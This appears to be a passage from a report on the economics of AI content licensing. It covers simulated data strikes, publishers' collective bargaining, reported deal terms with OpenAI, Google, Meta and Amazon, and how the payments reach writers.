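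Legislators can make exceptions, as Canada did with its Online News Act, which lets news businesses bargain with platforms as a group. In the United States, a similar bill cleared a Senate committee in 2022 but did not become law. Without an exemption, publishers can still decide independently to block AI crawlers, and Cloudflare blocks them by default on many new sites without any discussion among the owners. This is probably the closest thing to a lawful mass refusal in the United States, but nobody can negotiate a price for lifting the block on behalf of all the sites.

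### Simulated data strikes

Nicholas Vincent, a computer scientist, and several co-authors have studied what happens when people jointly withhold data. In a data strike, users stop supplying data to a company or delete what they have supplied, but may keep using its service. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated strikes against a film recommendation system in *Data Strikes*.

The researchers started with a million film ratings from 6,040 people. For each size of strike, they picked strikers at random, deleted their ratings, retrained the system and checked how well it ranked films that people were known to like. Strikers got a standard list based on average ratings. The researchers repeated this 250 times for each size.

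With everyone's data, the system found 77.4% of the films people liked. A strike by 30% of users reduced this to 76.7%, a drop of 0.7 points. Giving everybody the standard list would have reduced it by 1.4 points, so the strike destroyed about half of the benefit of personal recommendations. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced the system's performance to that of a method from 1999. Vincent and his co-authors considered a 30% strike realistic because surveys had found that 28% to 35% of consumers had taken part in boycotts or similar campaigns.

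The strike was weaker against a dataset 20 times larger, where it removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation. The difference between the datasets was much greater for people who had not joined. They lost 25.4% of the benefit in the small dataset but only 4.2% in the large one, where other people's ratings already covered the strikers' tastes. In the large dataset, 77% of users would have had to strike to hurt non-strikers as much as in the small one.

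This makes the result hard to apply to language models. In the large dataset, most of the damage came from worse recommendations for the strikers themselves. A novelist who withholds her books from OpenAI doesn't make ChatGPT worse at answering her own questions, so a writers' strike would have to work by making the model worse for everyone else, and that effect shrank. Language models are also trained on far larger collections than a film website's recommender.

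The simulated company also deleted the strikers' data and retrained. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *Data Leverage* that strikes based on deletion depend on regulators making companies do this. They cite one precedent, in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete customers' photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them. AI developers face no general duty to retrain when a writer objects.

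The results are more encouraging for specialists. When half of the horror fans went on strike, the system's results fell by 0.24% for the remaining horror fans and by 0.03% for everyone else. A group with unusual tastes is harder to replace, at least for people who share those tastes. By analogy, a few hundred medical publishers might gain more bargaining power by withholding text together than a much larger random collection of websites would.

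The researchers also simulated boycotts, in which users leave the service. When 30% of users boycotted, the share of liked films that the system delivered fell from 77.4% to 53.9%, mostly because the boycotters no longer received any. If the same is true of chatbots, a mass cancellation by subscribers would hurt an AI company more than an equally large strike by writers, though organisers would have to persuade subscribers to give up something useful.

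Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, suggest helping a competitor instead. They simulated a small company that received data from some of a large company's users. With data from 20% of the users, it got at least 80% of the way to the best possible performance on all four recommendation, image classification and text classification tasks. The diminishing returns that weaken a strike help contributors here, because the first data a company gets is worth the most.

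Publishers could try the same thing by licensing their work cheaply to a small AI company that pays fairly. But besides text, a newcomer to the chatbot market needs computing power, engineers and customers, which the simulation didn't include.

### When news disappeared from Google and Facebook

News publishers have already found out what happens when their work disappears from a large platform, in disputes over links and short extracts.

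In Germany, a 2013 law gave publishers rights over online extracts of their articles, and about 200 publishers used a collecting body called VG Media to demand payment from Google. In October 2014 Google said it would stop showing extracts and pictures from their sites and list only the headlines. Most of the publishers soon gave Google permission to show extracts for free. Axel Springer, which owns Bild, held out on behalf of four other sites. Within two weeks, their traffic from Google's search results had fallen by nearly 40% and from Google News by nearly 80%, and Springer gave in too. Google had kept its users and still had extracts from Spiegel Online and other large titles that had never joined VG Media.

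Spain tried to prevent this kind of retreat by barring publishers from waiving the fee. Google closed Google News in Spain in December 2014, just before the law took effect. The economists Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal later compared Spaniards who had used the service with similar people who hadn't. The former users read about 20% less news and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' own sites. Small publishers lost most of those page views, while large ones saw little change. Google could easily do without the service because it carried no advertising. It brought Google News back in 2022, after Spain changed the law to let publishers negotiate individually.

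Meta responded similarly in Canada. The Online News Act would have required it to pay for news on its platforms, so in August 2023 it began removing news from Facebook and Instagram there. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that a year later, news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms and 43% of their engagement across all social media. Early figures from web-tracking companies showed hardly any change in how many Canadians used Facebook or how long they spent on it.

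In Canada, Google instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year, which a single collective distributes. Parliament's budget officer had estimated that the law would bring publishers C$329 million a year from Google and Meta together. The payment shows that a platform will sometimes pay a group to keep news. But Google agreed under a law that required negotiation, so the payment is weak evidence of what publishers could have got without that law.

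The most direct measurement comes from a test Google ran to support its case in negotiations with European publishers. For two and a half months, it removed European news publishers' pages from its results for 1% of users in eight EU countries. In March 2025, it reported that these users used Google 0.8% less and that its advertising revenue did not measurably change.

Google designed the test and had an interest in the result. A short test on scattered users also can't show what would happen if Google lost European news permanently and a rival search engine advertised that it still had it. But the test imitated a nearly complete refusal by a continent's news publishers, and the effect on revenue was too small to detect. Even a group that includes every newspaper has little bargaining power if the platform's users mostly want other things. The Swiss experiment that removed 1,158 news publishers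 from a model's training text had a similar result.

### Why an AI answer is different from a link

In all these disputes, publishers wanted the links. Springer gave in because its four sites were losing readers from Google every day. A chatbot uses a publisher's reporting in the answer itself and sends back few readers, so the publisher loses less by refusing. A newspaper that relies on subscriptions could refuse ChatGPT for years without losses on Springer's scale, although it may still lose some readers by blocking AI companies. Google's AI Overviews are harder to refuse, because they appear in the same search results that publishers still depend on.

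An AI company may also lose more than a search engine does when publishers refuse access. A search engine that drops a newspaper has one fewer link, but a chatbot that can't read the newspaper may get the answer wrong. Google's test measured advertising revenue, and few companies want to advertise beside a search for war news. Someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant might cancel if it keeps getting the news wrong, even on questions that would never have attracted an advertisement.

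The difference between links and answers means publishers lose less by holding out, but it doesn't make their reporting harder to replace. Some chatbots answered most questions about BBC stories without citing any BBC pages, and users often can't tell when a source is missing. Publishers would still need a group that includes most of the outlets reporting the same events, or one that supplies something nobody outside it has.

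### Setting standards and negotiating prices

Several groups of publishers now deal with AI companies collectively. Some agree on technical rules, which make licences easier to write and enforce. Others try to negotiate a price, which requires members who will refuse if the offer is too low.

SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights) belongs to the first kind. The BBC, Financial Times, Guardian, Telegraph and Sky News founded it in February 2026. More than 40 new members joined in October, including The New York Times, The Economist and The Atlantic (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). The coalition has over 80 members in more than 20 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*).

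SPUR's members make their own licensing deals rather than licensing through SPUR. The Times, for example, already licenses its work to Amazon for training and display. Separate deals should reduce SPUR's risk under competition law, but they also mean that an AI company can't lose access to all 80 members' work by failing to reach one agreement.

SPUR's main achievement so far is a standard it launched in October. According to Stanciuc, it gives AI companies a common way to record how their products find, draw on, credit and show articles, and to share those records with publishers. This could help a great deal with payment, because a publisher that knows how often an AI product uses its articles can tell whether an offer is low, and pay-per-use contracts can't work without such a count. But the records have to come from the AI companies, and those that pay nothing have little reason to supply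 them. The records might also disappoint some publishers by showing how seldom their work is used.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) has a standard for machine-readable licence terms and has set up a separate body, the RSL Collective, which plans to offer AI companies all its members' content for one price. Doug Leeds, a co-founder, told the Reuters Institute in 2026 that the collective had about 1,500 media members, including the Guardian, the Associated Press, People Inc. and Reddit. The members were still reviewing the licensing plan, which had not come into force.

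Members of the RSL Collective will be able to withdraw particular content or opt out of particular licences at any time. This flexibility presumably makes it easier to recruit large publishers, but it weakens the group in a dispute. An AI company that dislikes the collective price can directly approach the members it wants most, and Reddit already sells access separately. If the Collective can get any AI company to sign, it may therefore be most useful to small publishers that no AI company would otherwise contact.

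Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency, which has long collected fees for photocopying, has announced a licence for training generative AI, mainly for authors and publishers too small to negotiate alone. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* mentions it alongside similar efforts in Sweden and the United States, but notes that such licences remain rare in the EU. It also says that collecting bodies have too little bargaining power because AI companies can deal directly with large suppliers. A further weakness of the British licence is that a developer that trains its models abroad may not need permission from British copyright owners.

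Denmark has gone furthest. Its publishers formed a joint body, the DPCMO, in 2021, and it represents almost the entire news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the extracts shown in their search results, though it is still arguing with Google about the final price. It has also licensed its members' work to the AI company ProRata for a Danish chatbot. ProRata shares half of its revenue with publishers.

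But the DPCMO has no agreement with OpenAI or most of the other major AI developers. According to Karen Rønde, the DPCMO's chief executive, these companies declined its invitations to mediation or arbitration. In February 2026 the DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI. No Danish news organisation has made a separate deal with OpenAI, so the publishers have avoided the defections that broke the German group.

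Acting together evidently didn't give Danish publishers enough bargaining power. Denmark has about six million people, and OpenAI can give somewhat worse answers about Danish affairs without losing much business. In the table's terms, the DPCMO controls nearly all of the text on one small subject but very little of the world's text. Its largest member may even have lost a fee by staying with the group, if OpenAI would otherwise have made a deal with one Danish publisher, as it has elsewhere. Danish publishers may still win in court, but any payment would then result from copyright law, not from OpenAI's need for their articles.

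### Whether one licence could cover training

Collective licensing for training also faces a practical objection. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, doubts that anyone could run such a scheme on the necessary scale. A developer's training text includes work by nearly everyone who has posted on the web, and there is no complete record of who owns it (Samuelson, *Generative AI*, 2025). Even for published books, the author and the publisher may both claim the training rights, because neither had AI in mind when they signed the contract.

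Outside music, few existing bodies could collect the money. The Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, offers a licence for AI use, but Samuelson doubts that it holds enough rights. It also doesn't have the text itself, which is one reason developers go to publishers. Copyright owners would probably need an exemption from competition law to set prices together. A compulsory fee could also protect the largest AI companies from newcomers that can't afford it. Since nobody knows how much each work contributes to a model, Samuelson expects the cost of running the scheme would "likely swamp payouts".

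A rough calculation suggests that whether she is right depends on how many people share the money. Suppose AI companies paid $1 billion a year into a fund. If it were divided among the owners of 500,000 books, they would get $2,000 a book, enough to justify finding each owner and checking the claim. If it were divided among the 500 million people who have written something online, each would be due $2, and nothing would be left to pay them if handling each claim cost $5.

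Stratton (2025), in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees*, argues instead that AI companies can manage and afford licences for professionally published works. He treats the deals they have already signed as proof. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, say that collecting bodies are uniquely equipped to help owners earn money from AI. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells such licences, published their paper. Tech Policy Press carries a proposal for a new right over AI training. Creators would have to opt in, which would exclude material that nobody thought worth registering.

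These replies are somewhat persuasive for books and journals. The Anthropic settlement covers about 482,000 books, so a scheme of that size is evidently possible when the works are registered and have identifying numbers. But a single court-supervised payment is simpler than a licence that lasts for decades.

Samuelson and Stratton are partly talking about different schemes. Samuelson doubts that a developer could license everything it trains on, while Stratton says it could license what publishers own. Sag shares Samuelson's doubts and thinks a body like ASCAP would fail for language models. According to an essay in ProMarket, licensing everything will never be realistic. Licensing only publishers' works looks workable, but developers may not need those licenses, even if they are cheap, because they can train on everything else.

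The same problem affects Jurcys and Fenwick's suggestion, in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), that AI agents could negotiate on creators' behalf, so that even a blogger could sell a licence without paying a lawyer. This might well bring in owners who are now too small to deal with. But in the 100-archive example, contracts already cost nothing to make, and an owner negotiating alone still gets only 0.42. The agents could get more by coordinating their prices, but Jurcys and Fenwick list that kind of collusion among the market failures that someone would have to supervise.

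Governments could solve the problem of missing members by legislating for extended collective licensing, under which a licensing body's agreement also covers owners who never joined, unless they opt out. This would bring in the last few owners, who add most to a group's value, and developers would not have to search for them. In November 2024 Spain published a draft decree to introduce such a system for AI, but withdrew it two months later after authors' organisations objected. Wolters Kluwer considers extended licensing potentially the most balanced of the collective models, but notes that a national scheme works only within one country, while AI training crosses borders.

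Others would replace licensing with compulsory payments. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that no licensing market can cover most of the text that models learn from, and proposes that the EU make developers pay into a collective scheme instead. Mistral, a French AI company, called for a European levy earlier that year. Fagan (2026) would intervene more selectively, imposing a standard licence only where negotiations have failed and valuable material might disappear. He sees no need for extra protection where owners are unlikely to withdraw their work.

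Guaranteed payment can also mean that a creator's threat to leave no longer protects her sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a marketplace that sells two creators' work alongside AI imitations trained on it. Without payment for training, the marketplace has to keep the weaker creator selling, or she would leave and take her data with her. Once it must share its AI revenue, she will stay even if she sells nothing, so it raises the price of the creators' work and her sales fall to zero. Both creators earn more than before, but the weaker one now only supplies training data. The result depends on the marketplace losing her data when she leaves, which fits a stock-photo site much better than a language model trained on old copies of the web.

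## What AI companies pay, for what, and to whom

If some content owners have leverage over AI companies, their contracts should show it in the price, in what the money buys, and in whether the company pays again when the term ends. Most terms are secret. Everything-PR, a public-relations firm, lists more than 40 deals in *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026) but gives a dollar figure for only about one in five. Most of the deals lack confirmation from both parties.

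### The largest contracts

*Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) gives more detail on what each contract lets the AI company do. All the sums in the table are reported figures.

| Owner and buyer | Signed | Reported sum | Length | Content | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp, OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million in total | 5 years | Current and archived articles from its newspapers | Answers; improving OpenAI's products |
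| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year | At least 3 years | Current and archived articles from US and UK titles | Answers and training |
| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Several years | The Times, NYT Cooking, The Athletic | Summaries and excerpts; training |
| Reddit, Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Not stated | Users' posts | Training and search |
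| Reddit, OpenAI | May 2024 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Users' posts | ChatGPT and other products |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023 | About $13 million a year | 3 years | Bild, Welt, Politico, Business Insider | Summaries, including of paywalled articles; training |
| Financial Times, OpenAI | April 2024 | $5–10 million a year | Several years | Current and archived articles | Answers; probably training |
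| Condé Nast, Meta | Reported November 2026 | Not disclosed | Several years | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The $250 million figure includes credits for using OpenAI's technology, according to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) mentions permission to display articles in answers and to "enhance its products", a loose phrase that could well include training.

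Condé Nast's contract with Meta became known because its departing chief executive mentioned it at a company meeting, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). Apple has reportedly made offers to more than 20 news organisations. News Corp announced an agreement with Apple in October 2025. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, called it "significant" but did not give a sum.

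The contracts in the table that have an annual value, plus two Indian ones worth a reported $8 million, total a little over $200 million a year. News Corp and Reddit get about three-quarters of that. These prices are at least consistent with the 100-archive example, in which a large owner could expect more per archive than a small one.

The payments are small relative to the revenue of both sellers and buyers. Amazon's payment is a little under 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. News Corp's two contracts could bring it $100 million a year, about 1.2% of its revenue in the year to June 2025. Google's payment matters more to Reddit, at nearly 5% of Reddit's 2024 revenue. OpenAI's known payments come to roughly $80 million a year, about 0.6% of its reported 2025 revenue of $13 billion. Even if undisclosed contracts tripled that total, OpenAI would be paying under 2% of its revenue. Meta's $50 million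 is about 0.03% of its 2024 revenue.

Under the Nash formula, the price depends on what the AI company would lose without the deal. A rich company may lose no more than a poor one, so the fact that AI companies could afford to pay more doesn't necessarily raise the price.

Revenue also understates how much licensing is worth to a publisher, because selling access to existing articles costs little. In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Rob Kelly, who hosts a media-business show and keeps a spreadsheet of 99 deals, calls licensing income "gravy". He once ran a business that sold a feed of a million magazine articles to companies such as Bloomberg, and its revenue was close to pure profit because the articles already existed. He thinks News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI could exceed the profit of most of its publications. However,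 low costs also weaken a publisher's bargaining position, because buyers know it is better off accepting a low offer than getting nothing.

People Inc. has the most visible licensing income. Davies reports that it had $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. At that rate, it would earn over $200 million a year from this category, compared with total revenue of about $1.8 billion in 2024. But Apple News is an app where people read the articles themselves, so AI licensing must be only part of the total, and People Inc. hasn't published how much. USA Today Co. also reported "notable" AI licensing revenue for the first time in early 2026, according to Digiday, but gave no figure.

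### From training to answers

Kelly says the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By his count, about 40% to 50% of deals now emphasise training, and use in live answers is catching up. A contract can include training without emphasising it, so training's share of deals may have fallen less than it appears.

The contracts show a similar change. The Atlantic and Vox Media signed agreements in May 2024 that let OpenAI train on their archives, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). The Guardian and The Washington Post signed with OpenAI in 2025 for summaries, extracts and links. Le Monde's agreement with Perplexity that year explicitly excludes training. In November 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with Groupe Figaro, the publisher of Le Figaro, in similar terms to the Guardian's. But two of the largest recent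 contracts, Amazon's with the Times and Meta's with News Corp, cover training as well as answers.

This is what one would expect if developers can reuse old text for training but need new text for answers. It isn't conclusive, because the lawsuits also give AI companies a reason to avoid paying for training.

Mumsnet, a British parenting forum with more than six billion words of discussion, offered OpenAI a licence in 2024. Mumsnet's founder, Justine Roberts, said OpenAI replied that it was more interested in datasets that aren't easily accessible online. Few sites can have as much frank writing about family life, but anyone could read Mumsnet's, so OpenAI had little to gain from a licence. Mumsnet then began legal action.

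### Flat fees, crawls and uses

Under a flat fee, the AI company pays a fixed sum and uses the content as much as it likes. People Inc. has this arrangement with both OpenAI and Meta, and its executives describe each as "all you can eat". The publisher gets a predictable income, and the AI company doesn't have to track how much it uses. But the publisher learns little from the payment about which articles the AI company needed, and it loses all of that income if the company decides not to renew.

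Cloudflare introduced pay-per-crawl in July 2025. A site's owner sets a price for each request. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server replies with the price and a code that means "payment required". If the crawler accepts the price, it repeats the request with a promise to pay and receives the page. Cloudflare collects the money for the owner. This lets small sites charge without negotiating contracts. But after paying for one visit, an AI company can store the page and use it in any number of answers.

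Under pay-per-use deals, AI companies pay publishers when an assistant uses their content in an answer. People Inc. joined Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace on these terms in November 2025, with Microsoft's Copilot assistant as the first buyer. People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, told Digiday that the model was "a la carte" and that he was happy with either kind of deal. Reach, which publishes the Daily Mirror and many British local papers, has a usage-based contract with Amazon for the Alexa assistant and Amazon's Nova models.

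In an invented example, a publisher has 100,000 articles and can charge an AI company one cent either per crawl or per use. If the company fetches every article once, pay-per-crawl brings in $1,000. If it then uses 20,000 of the articles ten times each, pay-per-use brings in $2,000, and this revenue doubles if use doubles. The other 80,000 articles earn nothing under pay-per-use, although the company needed them on hand to find the right ones.

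Pay-per-use also exposes the publisher to the AI company's design decisions. In the Semrush data described earlier, the share of ChatGPT sessions that used search varied more than fourfold over 17 months. The income of a publisher paid by use could have varied as much, even if it published the same amount throughout.

### Google's pilots

Google has avoided the large lump sums that OpenAI and Meta pay. It is testing a version of pay-per-use that Davies and Guaglione call pay-per-value (*Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, 2026). Google pays a website when it judges that the site's content contributed significantly to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. Participants see a monthly sum in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, but not how Google calculated it. They can leave at any time. The scheme has appealed more to small and mid-sized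 publishers than to large ones.

Google is paying roughly 100 publishers for AI Overviews, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. Abu-Fadel (2026) summarises the payments in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*. One early participant is on course to earn more than $1 million a year, and another has received between $50,000 and $60,000. Some smaller sites got less than $1,000 over several months. Several small and mid-sized publishers say the payments equal about 0.1% of their advertising revenue, so a site with $2 million in advertising revenue would get about $2,000.

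The participants also say that Google pays more for some subjects, especially ones such as anime and gaming, which have keen audiences and less competing coverage. This is some of the best price evidence for the third premise, because Google seems to pay more where it has fewer substitutes. However, the evidence comes from a handful of publishers guessing at a secret formula, which Google could change at any time.

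In a separate pilot, News AI, Google pays news publishers to take part in features such as AI summaries on their Google News pages. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) describes the terms Google was reportedly offering in June 2026. Publishers that joined would have to give Google broad rights over their content, possibly including the right to train on it. Those that refused would eventually lose the annual fee they already received for having their articles featured in Google News, because Google planned to end the programme that paid it. The report rests on one unnamed source. Google said it was expanding its partnerships as people's news preferences changed.

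If the report is right, Google was asking publishers to give up more just to keep receiving a fee. Many seem to have accepted the offer. By October 2026 the pilot had more than 400 publications, including the Financial Times, CNN and Forbes, though it isn't public whether they all agreed to training.

### What happens when contracts end

Few contracts have run long enough to show whether AI companies will keep paying. The table lists the first known contracts to reach or near the end of their terms, along with Google's older news fees. Reddit said in its 2024 share prospectus that its data licences ran for two to three years. The entries marked "none reported" are based on Everything-PR's list of 26 November 2026.

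| Arrangement | Start and length | End of first term | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, OpenAI | July 2023, two years | July 2025 | None reported |
| Reddit, Google | Early 2024, two to three years | Early 2026 to early 2027 | None reported |
| Axel Springer, OpenAI | December 2023, three years | December 2026 | None reported |
| Future, OpenAI | December 2024, length not stated | Not stated | Renewed December 2026; sum not disclosed |
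| Google News fees | From 2020 | Google reportedly plans to end them | New programme reportedly demands broader rights |

Future's deal with OpenAI is the only clear renewal. Future publishes specialist titles such as PC Gamer and Tom's Guide, and OpenAI (2024) announced that the first agreement would bring content from more than 200 of Future's brands to ChatGPT. Future said then that the payment was "not financially material", which could still mean a few million pounds for a company with revenue of nearly £800 million. Product testing is a core part of Future's business, and earlier evidence suggested that product tests are among the hardest content to replace. But the 2024 payment, as Future described it, doesn't suggest that these tests gave the company much leverage.

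The press release *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026) says Future will keep supplying specialist news and lifestyle content. According to Kerr (2026), in *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership*, Future will also give all its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of OpenAI's chatbot, but Kerr doesn't report a sum. Future was cutting jobs at the time and had just posted an annual loss of £202.2 million, so it was in a poor position to hold out for more money. The renewal shows that OpenAI still wanted the arrangement after two years. But we don't know whether OpenAI pays more than before or pays partly in software, so the renewal can't count as evidence of lasting leverage by the standard set at the beginning.

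The silence about the Associated Press is also hard to interpret, because the two sides could have renewed the contract privately or let it lapse. The agency has found other buyers. Google has used its real-time news in Gemini since January 2025, and the AP is among 17 publishers with reported six-figure deals to supply business software through Snowflake, a data company. In November 2026 Adweek reported that Anthropic would use the agency's live election results in Claude, though neither has confirmed it. If Anthropic's first contract with a news publisher is for those results, it paid for information that is current and hard to get elsewhere, since few organisations count votes across the whole United States on election night.

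In March 2026, Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to about as much per year as OpenAI had agreed to pay in 2024. The top price for a large English-language archive and news feed doesn't seem to have collapsed, even though another AI company already had the same articles. But Meta was a new buyer, so its deal is only indirect evidence of what AI companies will pay when they renew. OpenAI's five-year contracts with News Corp and Le Monde run until 2029, as does the minimum term of Meta's contract with News Corp. The most informative renewals are therefore more than two years away.

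Some publishers think the market has already dried up, including the executive mentioned earlier who said talks had nearly stopped. A forecast for 2026 excerpted in Briefly's *Publishers will see no meaningful AI licensing revenue* called the market "effectively stalled", but it was too gloomy about the number of deals. In 2026 OpenAI signed its first partners in Brazil and India, then added LVMH's media division and Groupe Figaro in France within three days in November. Meta signed News Corp and, reportedly, Condé Nast.

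Both accounts can be true, because many of the new partners are in countries where OpenAI had few or none. An American publisher whose competitors signed in 2024 may well get no reply when it seeks a deal. Prices are also much lower outside the richest English-language markets. OpenAI reportedly pays about $5 million a year to the publisher of The Times of India and $3 million to the Indian Express Group. Village Media, a Canadian local-news company, got funding, technical help and credits for OpenAI's software, with no cash figure announced.

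France is a partial exception to the pattern of one partner per country. *OpenAI Licenses News Archives* reports that the 2024 agreements made Le Monde OpenAI's exclusive provider of French-language news. Two and a half years later, OpenAI also has deals with Les Echos, Le Parisien and Le Figaro, so the exclusivity must have ended or been narrower than it sounded. More partners improve OpenAI's coverage of France and give it more alternatives when Le Monde's contract comes up for renewal.

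### What the payments are for

An AI company may pay a publisher for something other than the publisher's articles, and the company's motive affects how long the payments are likely to last.

Some contracts settle or prevent lawsuits. Thomson of News Corp has said that if AI companies don't agree to pay, "we'll sue you". The Brazilian newspaper Folha sued OpenAI in August 2025 and demanded that it destroy models trained on Folha's work. The lawsuit ended in a partnership in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) presented the partnership as a way to bring high-quality journalism to ChatGPT's users, and it may have served both purposes. The Indian Express had also asked to join a lawsuit against OpenAI before it signed. The Times of India reportedly stayed out of that lawsuit and got the larger fee, which suggests that a publisher's size mattered more than the threat of a lawsuit.

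Unlike the Anthropic settlement, which covered only past copying, a licence for future articles can prevent new claims. Payments for such licences could last as long as the law favours owners or remains uncertain. Kelly expects OpenAI to settle with the Times before OpenAI goes public. If he is right, the price will partly reflect how much OpenAI's investors dislike an unresolved lawsuit worth billions of dollars.

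Other payments are for easier access. Google's first News AI agreements, in December 2025, paid for extended display rights and for delivery directly between computer systems. Tobitt says the agreements weren't content licences. Like payments for Wikipedia's paid service, such payments can last but are unlikely to exceed what the company would spend collecting the pages itself.

A growing number of deals help sell products and services. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI puts a "request a quote" button in ChatGPT, so someone looking for a plumber can become a customer of a business on Yelp. Condé Nast and Hearst license content to Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus. Publishing consultant David Buttle told Davies that Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could similarly support Meta's shopping features. According to WAN-IFRA (2026), the world association of news publishers, OpenAI's head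 of media partnerships has been promoting apps inside ChatGPT as a way for publishers to reach readers outside their own sites.

Kelly expects the Times to settle on terms like these, with subscriptions, games and recipes for sale inside AI answers. The paper's earlier agreement with Google included help with selling subscriptions and was worth a reported $100 million over three years, more per year than Amazon pays it for AI use. A publisher with something else to sell might reasonably accept a low licence fee, or none, in return for customers. The arrangement could last for decades, but it would depend on the appeal of the publisher's products, so it would do little for a writer who sells only text.

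AI companies also pay for goodwill. Starting in 2020, Google committed at least $1 billion to News Showcase, its earlier scheme for news publishers, and Tobitt notes that many people saw it as lobbying. Critics of the newer contribution pilot told Davies and Guaglione that it looked like "a legal fig leaf". Google is running the pilot while British and European regulators examine how the company treats publishers, and small payments to a hundred websites would be a cheap way to show that a market exists. In 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft gave $10 million to a journalism institute that funds AI work in American newsrooms, apparently without getting any articles in return.

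Meta's recent purchases are better evidence of a need for current content. It has been introducing its assistant, Muse, in new countries, where users ask about local news, sport and politics. Davies points out that Meta's contracts already include News Corp's British titles and Le Monde. Meta needs a source of news for each country, but in most of them it can choose between several sellers and may not need to sign them all.

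### Who receives the money

Kelly describes a squeeze on mid-sized publishers. Large publishers have lawyers who can negotiate or sue, and small ones mostly want AI products to mention them. A regional newspaper group or a trade publisher with fifty staff has no legal department and little to gain from being mentioned, and an AI company can usually do without its content.

Intermediaries let publishers sell their content without a contract of their own, in return for part of the revenue. ProRata, which runs an answer engine on licensed articles, has signed more than 500 publications and keeps 50%. Bria, an AI company that made an agreement with the News/Media Alliance, an American trade body, in March 2026, also keeps half. Each of the Alliance's roughly 2,200 members can decide whether to join. Perplexity announced a $42.5 million pool for publishers in 2025 and has said it will keep 20%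 of the revenue from the subscription that funds the pool. Some of these companies also run the AI product, so their share pays for more than a broker's work.

A generous percentage of revenue is worth little if there is hardly any revenue. As far as Kelly knows, ProRata's publishers haven't received anything yet. Brookings warns that the cuts intermediaries take now will be hard to change once the industry gets used to them. That seems right for any marketplace that attracts most of the buyers, since publishers would then have few other buyers to sell to.

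When AI companies pay publishers, the people who write the content get at most a share of that money. Suppose a subscriber pays $10 for an answer engine on ProRata's terms, and the engine's answers draw equally on ten publishers. The publishers get $5 between them, or 50 cents each. If one publisher follows the rule at Le Monde, where journalists receive 25% of AI revenue, its journalists share 12.5 cents.

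Large flat fees give each writer more, but not enough to live on. If the Times applied Le Monde's rule to its Amazon contract, each of its more than 2,000 journalists would get roughly $2,500 to $3,100 a year. Book authors have received a similar amount from a single sale. HarperCollins reportedly offered them $2,500 per title for a three-year licence, half of what Microsoft paid, and they could refuse.

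Freelancers often get nothing from these deals. In 2001 the US Supreme Court held that the New York Times and other publishers had needed freelancers' permission to put their articles into electronic databases. Publishers responded by asking for those rights in advance, and many standard contracts now transfer them. A freelancer who has signed such a contract can't license the article to an AI company, and usually isn't covered by an agreement like the one at Le Monde. A freelancer who kept the rights would still have to find an AI company willing to license a few dozen articles.

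Forum users have even less bargaining power. If Reddit divided the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays it among the roughly 100 million people who visited the site each day in late 2024, each would get 60 cents a year. An equal split would be unfair to the few who write detailed answers, but to pay them more, Reddit would have to identify them and decide what each answer was worth. Users could stop posting, as some did during a protest in 2023, but Reddit already has their old posts, and its contract with Google doesn't depend on any one user.

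## What happens to bargaining power if less is written

Even if most owners have little leverage today, AI companies might have to pay them eventually, because writers who can't earn a living will stop writing. Radsch's warning that AI products could ruin the publishers they rely on is a version of this argument. Its steps are:

1. AI answers replace visits to the pages they draw on.
2. The owners of those pages lose revenue.
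3. The owners publish less, or close.
4. AI answers get worse.
5. AI companies pay to keep the writing coming.

The early steps of the argument hold for some kinds of writing. The last step is the hardest to defend, because an AI company can be hurt when publishers close and still have no reason to pay any of them.

### Whether AI answers replace visits

Some people who build AI products think these products draw readers away from publishers. In September 2026 a Manhattan court unsealed internal documents that publishers had cited in their case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, called AI products "largely substitutive" and expected them to become more so as they improved. Koebler (2026) reports in *'Doom Loop'* that an OpenAI engineer testified that "no matter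 how prominently we show the links, users won't click".

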